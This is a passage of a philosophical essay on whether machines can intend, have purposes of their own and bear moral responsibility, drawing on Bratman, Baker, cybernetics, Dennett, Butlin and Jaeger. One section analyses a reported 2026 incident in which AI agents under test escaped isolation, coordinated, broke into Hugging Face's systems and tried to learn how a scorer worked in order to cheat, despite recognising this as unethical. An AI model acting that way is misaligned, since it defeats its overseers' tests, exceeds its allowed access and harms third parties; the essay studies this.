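Bratman also uses the roles to separate what we intend from what we merely expect. In one of his examples, two pilots each expect their bombs to kill children. One is trying to kill them to terrorise the population, and the other is trying to destroy a nearby weapons factory. If the children were about to leave the area, the first pilot would have a problem to solve, but the second wouldn't. This suggests that researchers can test a machine by changing the circumstances and seeing which outcome it adjusts its behaviour to preserve.

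A typical chess program fails Bratman's conditions. It may calculate a line twelve moves long, play the first move, and start again on the next turn with no commitment to the rest. But programmers can build in something closer to commitment. In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack described a design for a program that stores the plans it has adopted, filters out options that conflict with them, and reconsiders only under certain conditions. Researchers have since built many "belief–desire–intention" programs along these lines. If an intention is whatever plays the role Bratman describes, some of these programs have simple intentions. Searle's objection to meaning in machines would apply to their stored plans too, but it isn't specific to intention.

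Claude's activity for "rabbit" played part of the role of an intention. It settled how the line would end, and the model still had to find words that led there. But it was needed for only one line, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have kept that ending if something had made another more attractive.

AI agents can keep a commitment for much longer, because a plan they have written can stay in the model's input at every later step, but the plan may not guide what the agent does. In the experiments by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the best system solved 78% of solvable tasks when it only had to write out a plan. When agents had to act one step at a time, and a single impossible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. Yet acting should have been no harder, since an agent could have asked for the full description, written out a plan and followed it. Most of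 the agents changed things much more often than they checked the current state.

The same agents and planners recognised fewer than 10% of impossible tasks. This need not count against their having intentions. Bratman thinks it is irrational to intend what one believes to be impossible, but the systems mostly failed to notice that the tasks were impossible, much as people go on looking for keys that somebody else has taken. If anything, the agents were too persistent. Their main weakness was in monitoring, and a commitment is of little use without it. The four models tested included the fairly old Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the strongest current models may do better.

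### Does an intention need an "I"?

Lynne Rudder Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, sets a different condition:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

To explain the second premise, Baker imagines J. Johnson, a New York millionaire who is hit on the head and wakes up in Vermont with no memory of who he is. He reads in the newspaper about the missing millionaire J. Johnson, and believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but that he himself is not. Later he wins the lottery on the same day that he reads that J. Johnson's business has collapsed, and he comes to believe that he is wealthy but J. Johnson is not. So thinking "I am wealthy" is not the same as thinking that a particular person is wealthy, even if one is that person.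 Baker follows Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to endorse a thought of the form "I shall do A". On this view, someone who could think only "J. Johnson shall do A" would not have an intention.

Baker supports the third premise by arguing that a computer's "I" is just another name for the computer. A badly programmed machine could answer every question about itself as if it were the machine next to it, but a person who says "I have heartburn" can't be mistaken about whose heartburn she means. Baker also argues that nobody could program a first-person perspective, because no rule can derive it from third-person facts about oneself. Oedipus knew that Laius had been killed at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at one, but he still didn't realize that he was Laius's killer.

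Don Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, replies that the second premise asks too much even of people. He imagines a caveman called Thog who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and scrambles up a tree. If Thog had to think "I shall climb this tree" first, he would probably be eaten. Berkich prefers Donald Davidson's account, on which someone does A with the intention of doing B if they favour doing B, believe that doing A will achieve it, and do A because of these attitudes. The attitudes must also cause the action in the right way. Suppose Smith wants to go to London, England, but boards a plane bound for London, Ontario. If a hijacker diverts it to England, she gets what she intended only by luck. This account doesn't require the thought "I". The agent's belief must be about itself, but Berkich argues that this requires only self-representation, not self-consciousness.

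Berkich also objects to Baker's picture of programming. He says she treats every machine like a wind-up toy car that follows a route cut into a plastic disc. But a machine with sensors can pick up information that no programmer had, and a learning machine can in effect cut new notches in its own disc. His example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. People on Earth chose their destinations, but the rovers mapped the ground, compared possible routes and picked one. He calls this intention "of the crudest sort" and admits he hasn't shown that a machine can have beliefs and desires.

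Berkich's reply to the second premise is convincing in Thog's case, but it doesn't cover every kind of intention. Bratman is mainly interested in plans for the future, and Ana's plan to catch a train has to be connected somehow to what she herself will do on Friday. J. Johnson might read that J. Johnson is due in Porto on Friday and do nothing.

A machine could have this connection, though. A warehouse robot might receive the message "Unit 7 has a low battery" with no record that it is Unit 7. It would store the message and carry on working. When its own battery gauge read low, it would drive to the charger. The stored message and the gauge reading differ in much the same way as J. Johnson's two beliefs, because only the gauge reading makes the robot recharge. Baker claimed that no description of a computer's states needs the equivalent of "he himself", but describing this robot without it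 would leave out why the robot drives to the charger. Oedipus shows that people can't always infer a first-person belief from third-person facts, but babies don't acquire a first-person perspective by inference either, which weakens her argument about rules.

Baker could answer that the robot cannot think of its states as its own. In later work, which Berkich describes, she distinguished a rudimentary first-person perspective from a robust one. A dog that buries a bone and later digs it up has only the rudimentary kind. It reasons from its own position in the world without any concept of itself, and Baker counted it as a minimal agent. Only beings with a robust perspective can think of themselves as themselves, and she reserved rational and moral agency for them. The warehouse robot and the Mars rovers are fair candidates for a rudimentary perspective, unless having one requires a living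 body or experience.

It is much harder to say whether a language model could have the robust kind of first-person perspective. Baker rightly says that using "I" fluently, as models do, no more proves this than printing the word "pain" proves that a machine is suffering. Jack Lindsey's experiments are more relevant because the model's reports depended on its internal activity, but those reports were unreliable. *Baker's Argument*, a philosophy page close in wording to Berkich's paper, says the real question is whether small, precise steps could produce a first-person perspective, and that nobody has any idea. It still presumes that they couldn't, because it treats the question as part of the problem of machine consciousness. That presumption is doubtful, since Baker's 1981 argument concerns how a being refers to itself and does not rest on what its experiences are like.

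Whether present systems intend anything depends on which conditions we accept. Planning programs can meet Bratman's main conditions if their designers build in lasting commitments. Language-model agents seem to meet some of them, less reliably, and nobody has shown that any machine meets the condition Baker set in 1981. Her condition may be right for making a promise, which involves presenting oneself to someone else as bound, but it seems too strong for intending to catch a flight. A travel program that searches only for hotels near the airport because it has settled on the late flight is using its plan the way Bratman says we use our intentions, no matter who wanted the trip.

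## Does a machine have purposes of its own?

A travel program's plan serves a purpose, but that purpose may be only the traveller's. According to step 5 of the argument, machines have no purposes of their own. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that some machines do. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces their idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns that could predict where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

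Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By a goal they meant a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to something else. They argued that some machines are not purposeful in this sense. A clock is useful to its owner, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A gun works the same way whether a person aims it or fires it at random. But a torpedo that steers towards its target is "intrinsically purposeful", because signals from the target control its course.

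The torpedo uses negative feedback, which means the remaining error controls what the machine does next in a way that reduces the error. A household thermostat works on the same principle. In older models, a strip of two metals bends as the air cools. With the dial at 20 degrees, the strip might close a switch at 19, which starts the boiler, and open it again at 21. By the 1943 definition, the thermostat and its boiler behave purposefully.

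A machine that uses feedback to follow a moving light may overshoot, turn back too hard, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and his colleagues compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth.

They also argued that purpose is compatible with ordinary causes. Scientists distrusted teleology, or explanation by goals, because it seemed to require a later event to cause an earlier one. In a feedback device, the error comes before the correction it causes, so a completely deterministic machine can have a purpose. If this is right, Wyard cannot show that a machine lacks purposes by tracing its movements to outside causes.

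### Taylor's and Jonas's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the definition in 1950. He thought it covered far too much, since almost anything that moves ends up in some definite relation to something else, as a runaway lorry does when it comes to rest against a wall. He also pointed out that people pursue things that do not exist. Someone who searches a drawer for a key that isn't there is acting on purpose, but the key cannot send her any signals.

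Feedback answers the first objection fairly well, because the lorry would not change course if somebody moved the wall. The second objection requires a change to the theory, so that a representation of the key guides the search, rather than the key itself. A thermostat has something a little like such a representation. In a house with broken windows, it may run the boiler all night without the room ever reaching 20 degrees, and the dial setting and the present temperature control it throughout.

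Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that scientists must be able to recognise purpose from what a thing does, without speculating about what kind of thing it is. Hans Jonas rejected this in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He distinguished carrying out a purpose from having one. A torpedo carries out the purpose of whoever fired it. An animal also senses and moves, but because it needs something, such as food, and will die if it fails to get it. Nothing is better or worse for a thermostat. It works equally well with the dial at 20 or at 5, and frozen pipes are bad only for the household.

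Jonas's distinction is hard to state without circular definitions. Sowa, in *Agents*, notes that an agent is something that acts on purpose, while a purpose is an agent's intention. He thinks such circles are unavoidable with basic terms, but that we can break this one by identifying which features of living agents matter and then looking for them elsewhere. Philosophers have proposed several features that might matter.

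### Goals as useful predictions

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and goals and expect it to act rationally on them. On Dennett's view, something has a goal if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, and no deeper inner fact is needed.

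A chess program passes this test easily. Hardly anyone could predict its moves from the voltages in its chips, but a good player can predict that it will take an undefended queen. A bacterium passes too, since we can predict where it will swim by supposing that it is after food. A thermostat barely passes. We can say that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is too cold, but "the switch closes at 19" predicts the same thing. Dennett was willing to credit thermostats with a few simple beliefs, but he noted that the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank if connected to different equipment, so very little about it is specific to temperature. A thermostat that could also read weather forecasts, close the blinds and order fuel would suit far fewer other jobs.

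Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses Dennett's account for the most basic kind of goal. A system has such a goal if it reaches some state from many different situations and maintains that state when disturbed. In his view, a pocket calculator does not have the goal of giving correct answers, because it does not keep seeking or maintaining any state. A thermostat does maintain a state, so it seems to have a goal in this minimal sense, if describing it that way is useful.

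One might object that this makes goals depend on the observer. A being that could calculate the path of every electron in a chess computer would not need to attribute to it the goal of winning. Dung replies, following Dennett, that the patterns are objective even though we need the intentional stance to see them. The program takes the queen whether it runs on old chips or new ones, and a list of electron paths would not show what these cases have in common. This is a good reply, but it does not address Jonas's distinction, because a torpedo's behaviour is just as predictable whether the purpose is its own or the navy's.

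### Functions, and learning by reward

A heart is supposed to pump blood, because hearts that did so helped our ancestors survive. This function sets a standard that nobody needs to have in mind, as does the fly-catching function of Millikan's frogs. The bacterium's swimming mechanism also has this kind of function, and the states of a trained network may too. A thermostat's function, by contrast, comes from the people who make and buy it.

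But having a function isn't the same as having a goal. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, points out that a heart can perform its function well or badly without being an agent. He asks what kind of history produces goals, starting from Dretske's theory, in which learning is essential. Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. A state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because of this correlation. For Dretske, the bird's pecking is then an action. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with something in its surroundings, since its strip bends when the room is cold, but engineers connected the strip to the boiler and the thermostat learned nothing.

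Dennett asked why learning should count for more than evolution or design. Butlin mentions two possible answers, though he admits that more needs to be said: without the learning requirement, plants and simple devices would count as agents, and an agent should depend less on what its designer knew. Butlin himself objects that Dretske's conditions for agency are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. Some of its internal states came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" partly because of that correlation. It therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it does not seem to have any goal.

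Butlin argues that the difference lies in the type of learning. AlexNet received the correct answer after every picture, and its own answer did not affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives only a numerical reward, and its output affects the situation it faces next. To do well, the system must learn that an output can be worth producing because of what it makes possible later.

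One common method keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, the system adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. A thermostat could learn this way, with γ at 0.9 and each adjustment covering half the error. Heating the house at six in the morning has a reward of −1 because it uses fuel. A warm house at seven, when the family gets up, has a reward of 10, and a cold one 0. All the estimates begin at 0.

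On the first morning the thermostat happens to heat at six. The error is −1, so its estimate for heating then falls to −0.5. At seven the house is warm, and the estimate for that situation rises to 5. If the thermostat tries heating at six again the next day, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 5 − (−0.5), or 4, and the estimate rises to 1.5. The estimate for leaving the boiler off is still 0, so the thermostat will now tend to heat an empty kitchen at six, at a cost, because this leads to a warm house at seven.

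By Butlin's test, this thermostat is a minimal agent but the ordinary one isn't. AlphaZero also passes because it learned by playing, while Deep Blue probably fails. A language model after its first stage of training looks more like AlexNet, since developers compare each prediction with the actual next word and the prediction doesn't change what comes next. Later training with rewards for completing multi-step tasks would make it an agent by the same test. It could have goals even though people chose the rewards, just as an animal can have the goal of reaching honey without having chosen to find sugar sweet.

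### Agency by degrees

Dung doubts that any single test of agency can serve every purpose we have for the concept. He describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and acting for reasons. Two systems can therefore differ on these dimensions without either being more of an agent overall. A chatbot that only produces text scores lower on efficacy than a thermostat, which heats a room. Dung also rates ChatGPT low on autonomy because it does nothing until prompted. An AI agent scores higher than a chatbot on efficacy and somewhat higher on autonomy.

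He also separates two levels of goal-directedness. The learning thermostat is at the lower level, which psychologists call habitual control. It has learned that heating at six is good, but it does not separately represent a warm kitchen and how good that is. If the family started to prefer cold mornings, it would keep heating until several low rewards had reduced its estimate of the value of heating. A system at the higher level represents what each action leads to and how valuable the result is, so it could change its behaviour as soon as it learned of the new preference.

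Acting for reasons is the most demanding dimension. Dung proposes that it is enough for an agent to have beliefs and be able to reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them. He assumes that this doesn't require consciousness and acknowledges that the assumption is controversial. It is an open question whether a language model that writes "my reason was" is reflecting on a reason or only producing a likely sentence.

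### Jaeger's case that only organisms have goals

The organisational account is closer to Jonas's view. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for agency. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, be a source of its interaction with them, and regulate that interaction by norms that its own activity generates. A thermostat fails at least the first and third conditions, because a factory made its casing and its norm is a dial setting. A language model fails the same two, because running it doesn't help keep it in existence or set its standards.

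Jaeger develops this approach into an argument about all algorithms, beginning with how a cell makes itself. Metabolism produces the materials for proteins and membranes. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shapes, which requires the right chemical conditions inside the cell. To maintain those conditions, the cell needs a membrane with working proteins that let some substances through and keep others out. Each process restricts what the others can do and depends on them for its existence. Jaeger calls this organisational closure. The cell has to keep doing physical work to preserve this closure, so Jaeger claims that staying alive is the cell's own goal, which swimming towards food serves.

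Engineers separate programs from hardware as cleanly as they can, so that one computer can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. Genes specify enzymes, and enzymes copy and read the genes, as if the tape of a Turing machine produced the head that reads it. But genes don't spell out how a protein folds, which depends on physics and on the state of the whole cell. A program, by contrast, makes none of the equipment that runs it. People supply its sensors and motors, and the rules that connect it to them. The program also doesn't have to work to continue existing, because someone can store it, erase it and load it again.

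Jaeger adds that a program operates in a "small world" in which somebody has already defined every problem. Organisms live in a "large world" where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out what is relevant before they can solve anything. A bacterium does this when it distinguishes food from poison. He concludes that a program may have a purpose and even some autonomy, but always on behalf of a person.

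Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-production. Researchers have known for decades that patterns in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple rules, can produce more patterns like themselves. But Jaeger believes that such simulations are necessarily incomplete, and that they still run on hardware they did not make.

Applied to the four systems, the accounts lead to roughly these verdicts:

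| System | Intentional stance | Function | Learning by reward | Degrees of agency | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | A goal, but a barely useful description | From its makers | Not an agent | Some efficacy, almost nothing else | No goals |
| Bacterium | Simple goals | From natural selection | Not an agent, if learning is necessary | Low on three dimensions, nothing on two | Goals of its own |
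| Chess program | Goals within the game | From its makers or from training | AlphaZero is an agent, Deep Blue probably not | Some planning, little efficacy | No goals |
| Language-model agent | Many goals | From training | An agent, if trained with rewards | Efficacy and planning, with reasons in doubt | No goals |

### Is self-maintenance needed for purpose or only for life?

Jaeger describes a real difference between organisms and computers, but it may be the difference between living and non-living things rather than between things with goals and things without them. According to Sowa, Aristotle placed desire on a higher level than nutrition, with plants able to feed themselves but not to perceive or desire anything.

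People also have goals that do nothing to keep them alive. A composer may ruin her health to finish a symphony. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to relatives or other members of the species, and describes suicide as a tragic exception that takes considerable effort. This may explain how such behaviour evolved, but not why finishing the symphony is the composer's purpose, since it would be just as much her purpose if it helped nobody to survive.

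Goals could even explain self-preservation, rather than the other way round as Jaeger has it. *Agency from a causal perspective* points out that something that does not persist cannot coherently pursue a goal, which is probably why people want to preserve their own agency. The same article describes navigation systems as somewhat goal-directed, although they have no drive to preserve themselves. Jaeger would deny that they have goals at all, so this example won't persuade him, but the composer example is harder to dismiss.

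A candle flame raises another difficulty, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it, so it keeps itself going without instruction. Jaeger places the flame below organisms because it doesn't build the structures it depends on. That is true, but he needs to explain why building them turns a tendency to continue into a goal of continuing. The best explanation available is Jonas's, that an organism can fail in a way that matters to it. This makes sense of the idea that poison is bad *for* a bacterium, while no setting of the dial is bad for a thermostat. But having something at stake seems to be different from aiming at something, since a sleeping baby has a great deal at stake in the temperature of the room even when only the thermostat is regulating it.

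Suppose engineers give a mining robot the ability to make and replace all its own parts, including its chips. If this gives the robot goals, it seems odd that the way it finds and digs ore need not change at all. If the robot still has no goals, because the engineers specified the repairs, then Jaeger's argument depends on where a goal came from and not on self-maintenance. Bacteria did not choose the goal of surviving either. Nobody gave it to them, since natural selection isn't a person, but it still came from evolution before they existed.

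The claim about small worlds is weaker for recent systems. A family might ask an AI agent to find "somewhere nice for a weekend with Grandma", and the agent has to work out that stairs matter. Jaeger could answer that everything reaches the model as tokens in a format that people chose. Similarly, everything reaches the brain as nerve signals in a format that evolved, but the format doesn't determine which facts are relevant to Grandma.

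*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes instead that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. This criterion applies to both natural and artificial systems, and it may reverse Jaeger's ranking. A chess program compares the results of moves it never makes, whereas a bacterium may simply keep swimming as long as the food concentration is rising. Jaeger does attribute predictive models to bacteria, but in a very broad sense that includes simple evolved mechanisms.

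### Sub-goals and the people behind them

A critic could accept that machines set their own sub-goals and still claim that these mean nothing apart from the human goals they serve. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, make the related claim that current systems lack true goal-directed behaviour because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. At the other extreme, *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) describes AI agents as able to represent, evaluate and revise their own goals. An agent that gives up on a ferry and looks for a train has revised a sub-goal, which is a much smaller change than revising the goal of getting the customer to the island.

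An employer tells a courier to take a parcel to an island. The ferry isn't running, so she looks for someone with a boat. She needs a boat only to deliver the parcel, and delivering it was her employer's idea. Finding a boat is still her goal, and it explains why she is walking along the harbour. So the fact that a goal came from an instruction does not show that it belongs only to the person who gave the instruction.

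The critic can reply that the courier accepted the job for reasons of her own, such as her wages, and could refuse it. This is a real difference from a machine, since it shows that she has further purposes behind this one and may have endorsed it. But people often follow instructions without endorsing them or thinking about their reasons. A new clerk who files forms in triplicate because the office has always done so is still trying to file them correctly.

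Training can also produce goals that nobody wanted. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues used rewards to train a network to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end. Its designers wanted it to fetch the coin, so we can't explain its running to the right as serving their goal or anyone else's.

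The network in the game is a stronger case of purpose than a thermostat, though one might call the behaviour of both a malfunction. If someone holds an ice pack against a thermostat, the boiler will run until the house is unbearable, but the thermostat hasn't acquired the goal of overheating the house. It regulates only the temperature of its own strip, and would do nothing to protect the heat if someone opened a window in another room. The network jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies on its way to the wrong place. It had learned to reach the end of the level from many different positions, which is what Dung means by a minimal goal. People's actions produced that goal, but its content doesn't come from anything they wanted.

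### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have tried to measure how strongly language models pursue goals. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities toward a goal it is given. This definition distinguishes a model that can't do a task from one that has the ability but doesn't fully use it. The researchers measured how well each model did each part of a task separately, then calculated how well it would do the whole task if it used those abilities fully.

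For example, suppose random choices would earn 20 points, a model's abilities should earn it 80, and it earns 65. It has gained 45 of the 60 points above chance that its abilities make possible, or 75%. The study tested leading models from early 2025, made by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and most of them were not fully goal-directed. Encouraging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. The results may not hold for current models.

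The measurement concerns goals that people gave the models, so a perfect score would not show that a model had goals of its own. A thermostat would presumably score 100%, because it uses all of its very limited ability whenever the room is cold.

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a more general measure that does not require researchers to know the goal already. On this measure, a system is directed towards an outcome to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming it is doing its best to bring that outcome about. A mouse that wanders a maze at random scores low for wanting the cheese, and a mouse that takes the shortest path to it scores high.

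Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so nobody can tell a mouse that is searching from one that is wandering. MacDermott's measure gives both a score of zero. Taylor's example of the missing key raises the same problem. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the mouse's path can't show whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in the cheese, or relief from hunger, because all of these goals predict the same path. If there are two mice in the maze, each may adjust to what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. Looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, they argue, because researchers still have to decide which goals to look for and how finely to distinguish them. They conclude that a score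 shows only how well a researcher's model fits the system.

They are right that one number can't settle what a system's goal is. But experimenters can rule out many answers by changing the situation, for example by swapping the cheese for peanuts or feeding the mouse first. In the same way, the ice pack shows that a thermostat controls the temperature of its strip, not of the room. Some descriptions will always fit the evidence equally well, as they do for people. A woman running for a train may not know whether she wants that train or just to be home by eight until someone offers her a lift.

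### What were the Hugging Face agents after?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. METR judged that the attack seemed "primarily motivated" by learning how the scoring program decided whether an agent had passed, and less by stealing the answers.

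In one sense, "motivated" is a claim about what best predicts the agents' behaviour, and METR's evidence for that claim is fairly strong. The agents already had a way to produce the answers the tasks required, so they could have stopped if they were only after answers. They continued because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so only the agents' representation of the scorer can explain why they tried to get round one. A device that responds only to signals from its target, as the torpedo does, could not make that mistake.

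"Motivated" might also refer to the reasons the agents gave. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Written reasoning is weaker evidence than behaviour, as the maze experiments showed. METR also had to rely heavily on AI systems, which it calls often unreliable, to read the enormous record. But some behaviour fits the stated reasons. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each was only trying to raise its own score.

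A third meaning concerns the history that produced the behaviour. If training rewarded these models for passing automatic tests, then on Butlin's account passing could be a goal, and learning about the scorer could be a step towards it. Nobody outside OpenAI has established that this happened, so we know much more about what the agents were trying to do than about why they were disposed to try it. METR's investigation did not cover the causes in training, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists among METR's open questions whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

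Jaeger would say that "motivated" is only a metaphor, because the agents needed nothing and had no life to lose. He may be right that nothing was at stake for them. One agent began a message with "OH MY GOD!" when it found the others, but that doesn't prove it was excited. However, Jaeger had also argued that because such agents lack intrinsic goals, a general intelligence "running free outside its preconfigured computational environment" was extremely unlikely. The agents were not general intelligences by his definition, but their lack of needs didn't prevent them from getting outside the environment that people had set up for them.

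If the agents were not serving their own purpose, it is also hard to say whose they were serving. OpenAI wanted to find out what its models could do, and fooling the scorer would have defeated that aim. The critic of sub-goals can rightly point out that the agents would have done none of this without a task from OpenAI. But OpenAI's aim explains very little about why the agents dropped one method for another, while the aim of getting past the scorer explains a lot. Someone could stop a thermostat from overheating a house by taking away the ice pack, but to stop the agents they would have had to work out what the agents were trying to achieve and what they would try next.

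## Can a machine be responsible for what it does?

Even if the agents that broke into Hugging Face had aims that nobody gave them, that alone would not make it fair to blame them. A dog that steals food has an aim too, but that doesn't make it blameworthy. Step 5 ends with the claim that a program cannot be responsible, and "responsible" has several meanings.

In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, contributing to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator testified that she had got used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and tended to ignore them.

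An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* borrows some distinctions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The Therac-25 was causally responsible for the overdoses, as a storm can be for a flood. The operator had a role responsibility, because looking after the patient was part of her job. Legal liability concerns who must pay compensation or face punishment. Moral responsibility depends on what Hart called capacity, which is the ability to understand what a rule requires, reason about it and control one's conduct accordingly. A machine can clearly be responsible in the causal sense, and a robot that patrols a warehouse has a role. The dispute is about whether a machine can be morally responsible and, separately, what the law should do.

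Most accounts of moral responsibility require control and knowledge. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) adds that the person must have aimed at the act. Someone who tips coffee on a carpet to ruin it is to blame, but someone who spills it because a passer-by bumped into him usually isn't. Knowledge includes what a person should have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released a worm, a self-copying program, on the internet when worms were new. It spread much faster than he expected. Today we wouldn't excuse a programmer for failing to foresee that.

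Many philosophers also require free choice, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza explain as responsiveness to reasons. On their view, a person acts responsibly if the process that produces the act can recognise reasons to do otherwise and would sometimes act on them. A shoplifter who would leave the shop if she saw a guard meets this condition, while someone with an overwhelming compulsion to steal may not. The condition is compatible with determinism, so a deterministic machine could in principle meet it. A self-driving car can brake for a pedestrian, but it has no understanding that hurting people is wrong. A language model can generate a long explanation of why it is wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to knowing it.

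### Intending, feeling and committing oneself

In 2006 Deborah Johnson, who writes on the ethics of computing, set out five conditions for moral agency. The agent must have internal states such as beliefs and desires, including an intending to act. It must also behave outwardly, its internal states must cause that behaviour, the behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson accepted that computers meet four of the conditions but denied that they have intendings to act, which she thought come from an agent's freedom. In her view, computers behave from necessity once people have built them and put them to use.

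A compatibilist would reject that contrast, and on Bratman's account some programs may have simple intentions. Johnson has a better argument. Computers differ from rocks and rivers because their designs embody what designers and users want. If we treat the computer as an independent agent, she argues, we stop looking at the people who built it, switched it on and decided where it could operate. That is a serious practical worry, but it doesn't prove that the computer isn't an agent. The philosopher John Ladd pointed out that one person's responsibility doesn't cancel anybody else's. If a gang leader sends a man to rob a bank, both are to blame.

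In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that machines are not moral agents because they lack feeling. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. It could give money to charity or betray a friend, but would feel neither pity nor guilt. Véliz argues that it could not be a moral agent, because a being that has never felt pain cannot understand what it means to inflict it, and a being that feels nothing cannot value anything. She considers algorithms to be zombies of a limited sort. If a robot carries a woman's shopping because the bags are heavy, their weight is an instruction to the robot and not a reason, since it has no idea how aching arms feel.

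She adds that people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. This doesn't describe language models well, because a model may drop a restaurant with stairs when a customer mentions that a guest uses a wheelchair, without anyone reprogramming it. Véliz could answer that the model still doesn't care whether the guest gets in, which is her main point. But her argument works better for cruelty than for fraud or breaking a promise, where it is less obvious that understanding the wrong depends on having felt pain. She could reply that even fraud matters only to beings who can feel its effects. If that is right, good behaviour alone could never make a machine responsible, and nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine feels anything.

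Keshet argues that a language model's outputs are neither choices nor commitments. Drawing tokens at random makes an output unpredictable, but it doesn't make the output the model's own choice. He also doesn't think that reasoning models deliberate. Such a system may generate several answers and select the most frequent one, but he says it doesn't recognise them as competing reasons or endorse the one it selects.

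His example of a missing commitment is a model that generates a statement that people ought to keep their promises and later, in another context, generates a justification for breaking them. The model can't reconcile the two statements and isn't committed to either. People contradict themselves too, but a friend can remind them of what they said last week and ask them to explain. A model with no record of what it generated last week can't answer for it in this sense.

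Keshet is right about sampling, but that settles little, since a developer can switch it off by always taking the most probable token. His claim that sampling plays no part in training is less convincing. It is true of the first stage, but in later training with rewards a model learns from its own sampled outputs. Engineers can also give a model a lasting record of what it has undertaken to do. Switching off sampling and adding this record would answer his complaint about consistency, but not his deeper claim that a model has no point of view from which it could take an action as its own. Keshet says that a functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, can't answer this claim by pointing to inputs and outputs. But a functionalist can also point to the processes between them, and Keshet would then have to say what a point of view requires that no internal process could supply.

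### Tracing a machine's rules to their source

*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015) proposes a test of responsibility that doesn't mention feelings or meaning. A mousetrap deserves no praise, because people supplied the one rule it follows, to snap shut when something presses the trigger. For a more complicated machine, we ask what supplied its rules, then what supplied that supplier's rules, and so on. If every chain ends, after a finite number of steps, with people outside the system, those people hold all the responsibility. A learning program fails the test because it changes its own rules by a procedure that a programmer wrote. A machine could pass only if some chain looped back on itself for ever, so that the machine rewrote even the procedure by which it rewrites its rules.

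People avoid it, according to the paper, because an adult in her right mind supplies some of her own rules. But the abilities she uses to do this come from evolution and upbringing, and a network trained with rewards also helps to shape its own later behaviour. The argument needs a further reason to count her contribution and ignore the network's. The most likely reason is that engineers are people and evolution isn't, but then the argument faces the same difficulty as Mele's story of Diana and Ernie, where it is hard to say why a planner should matter so much.

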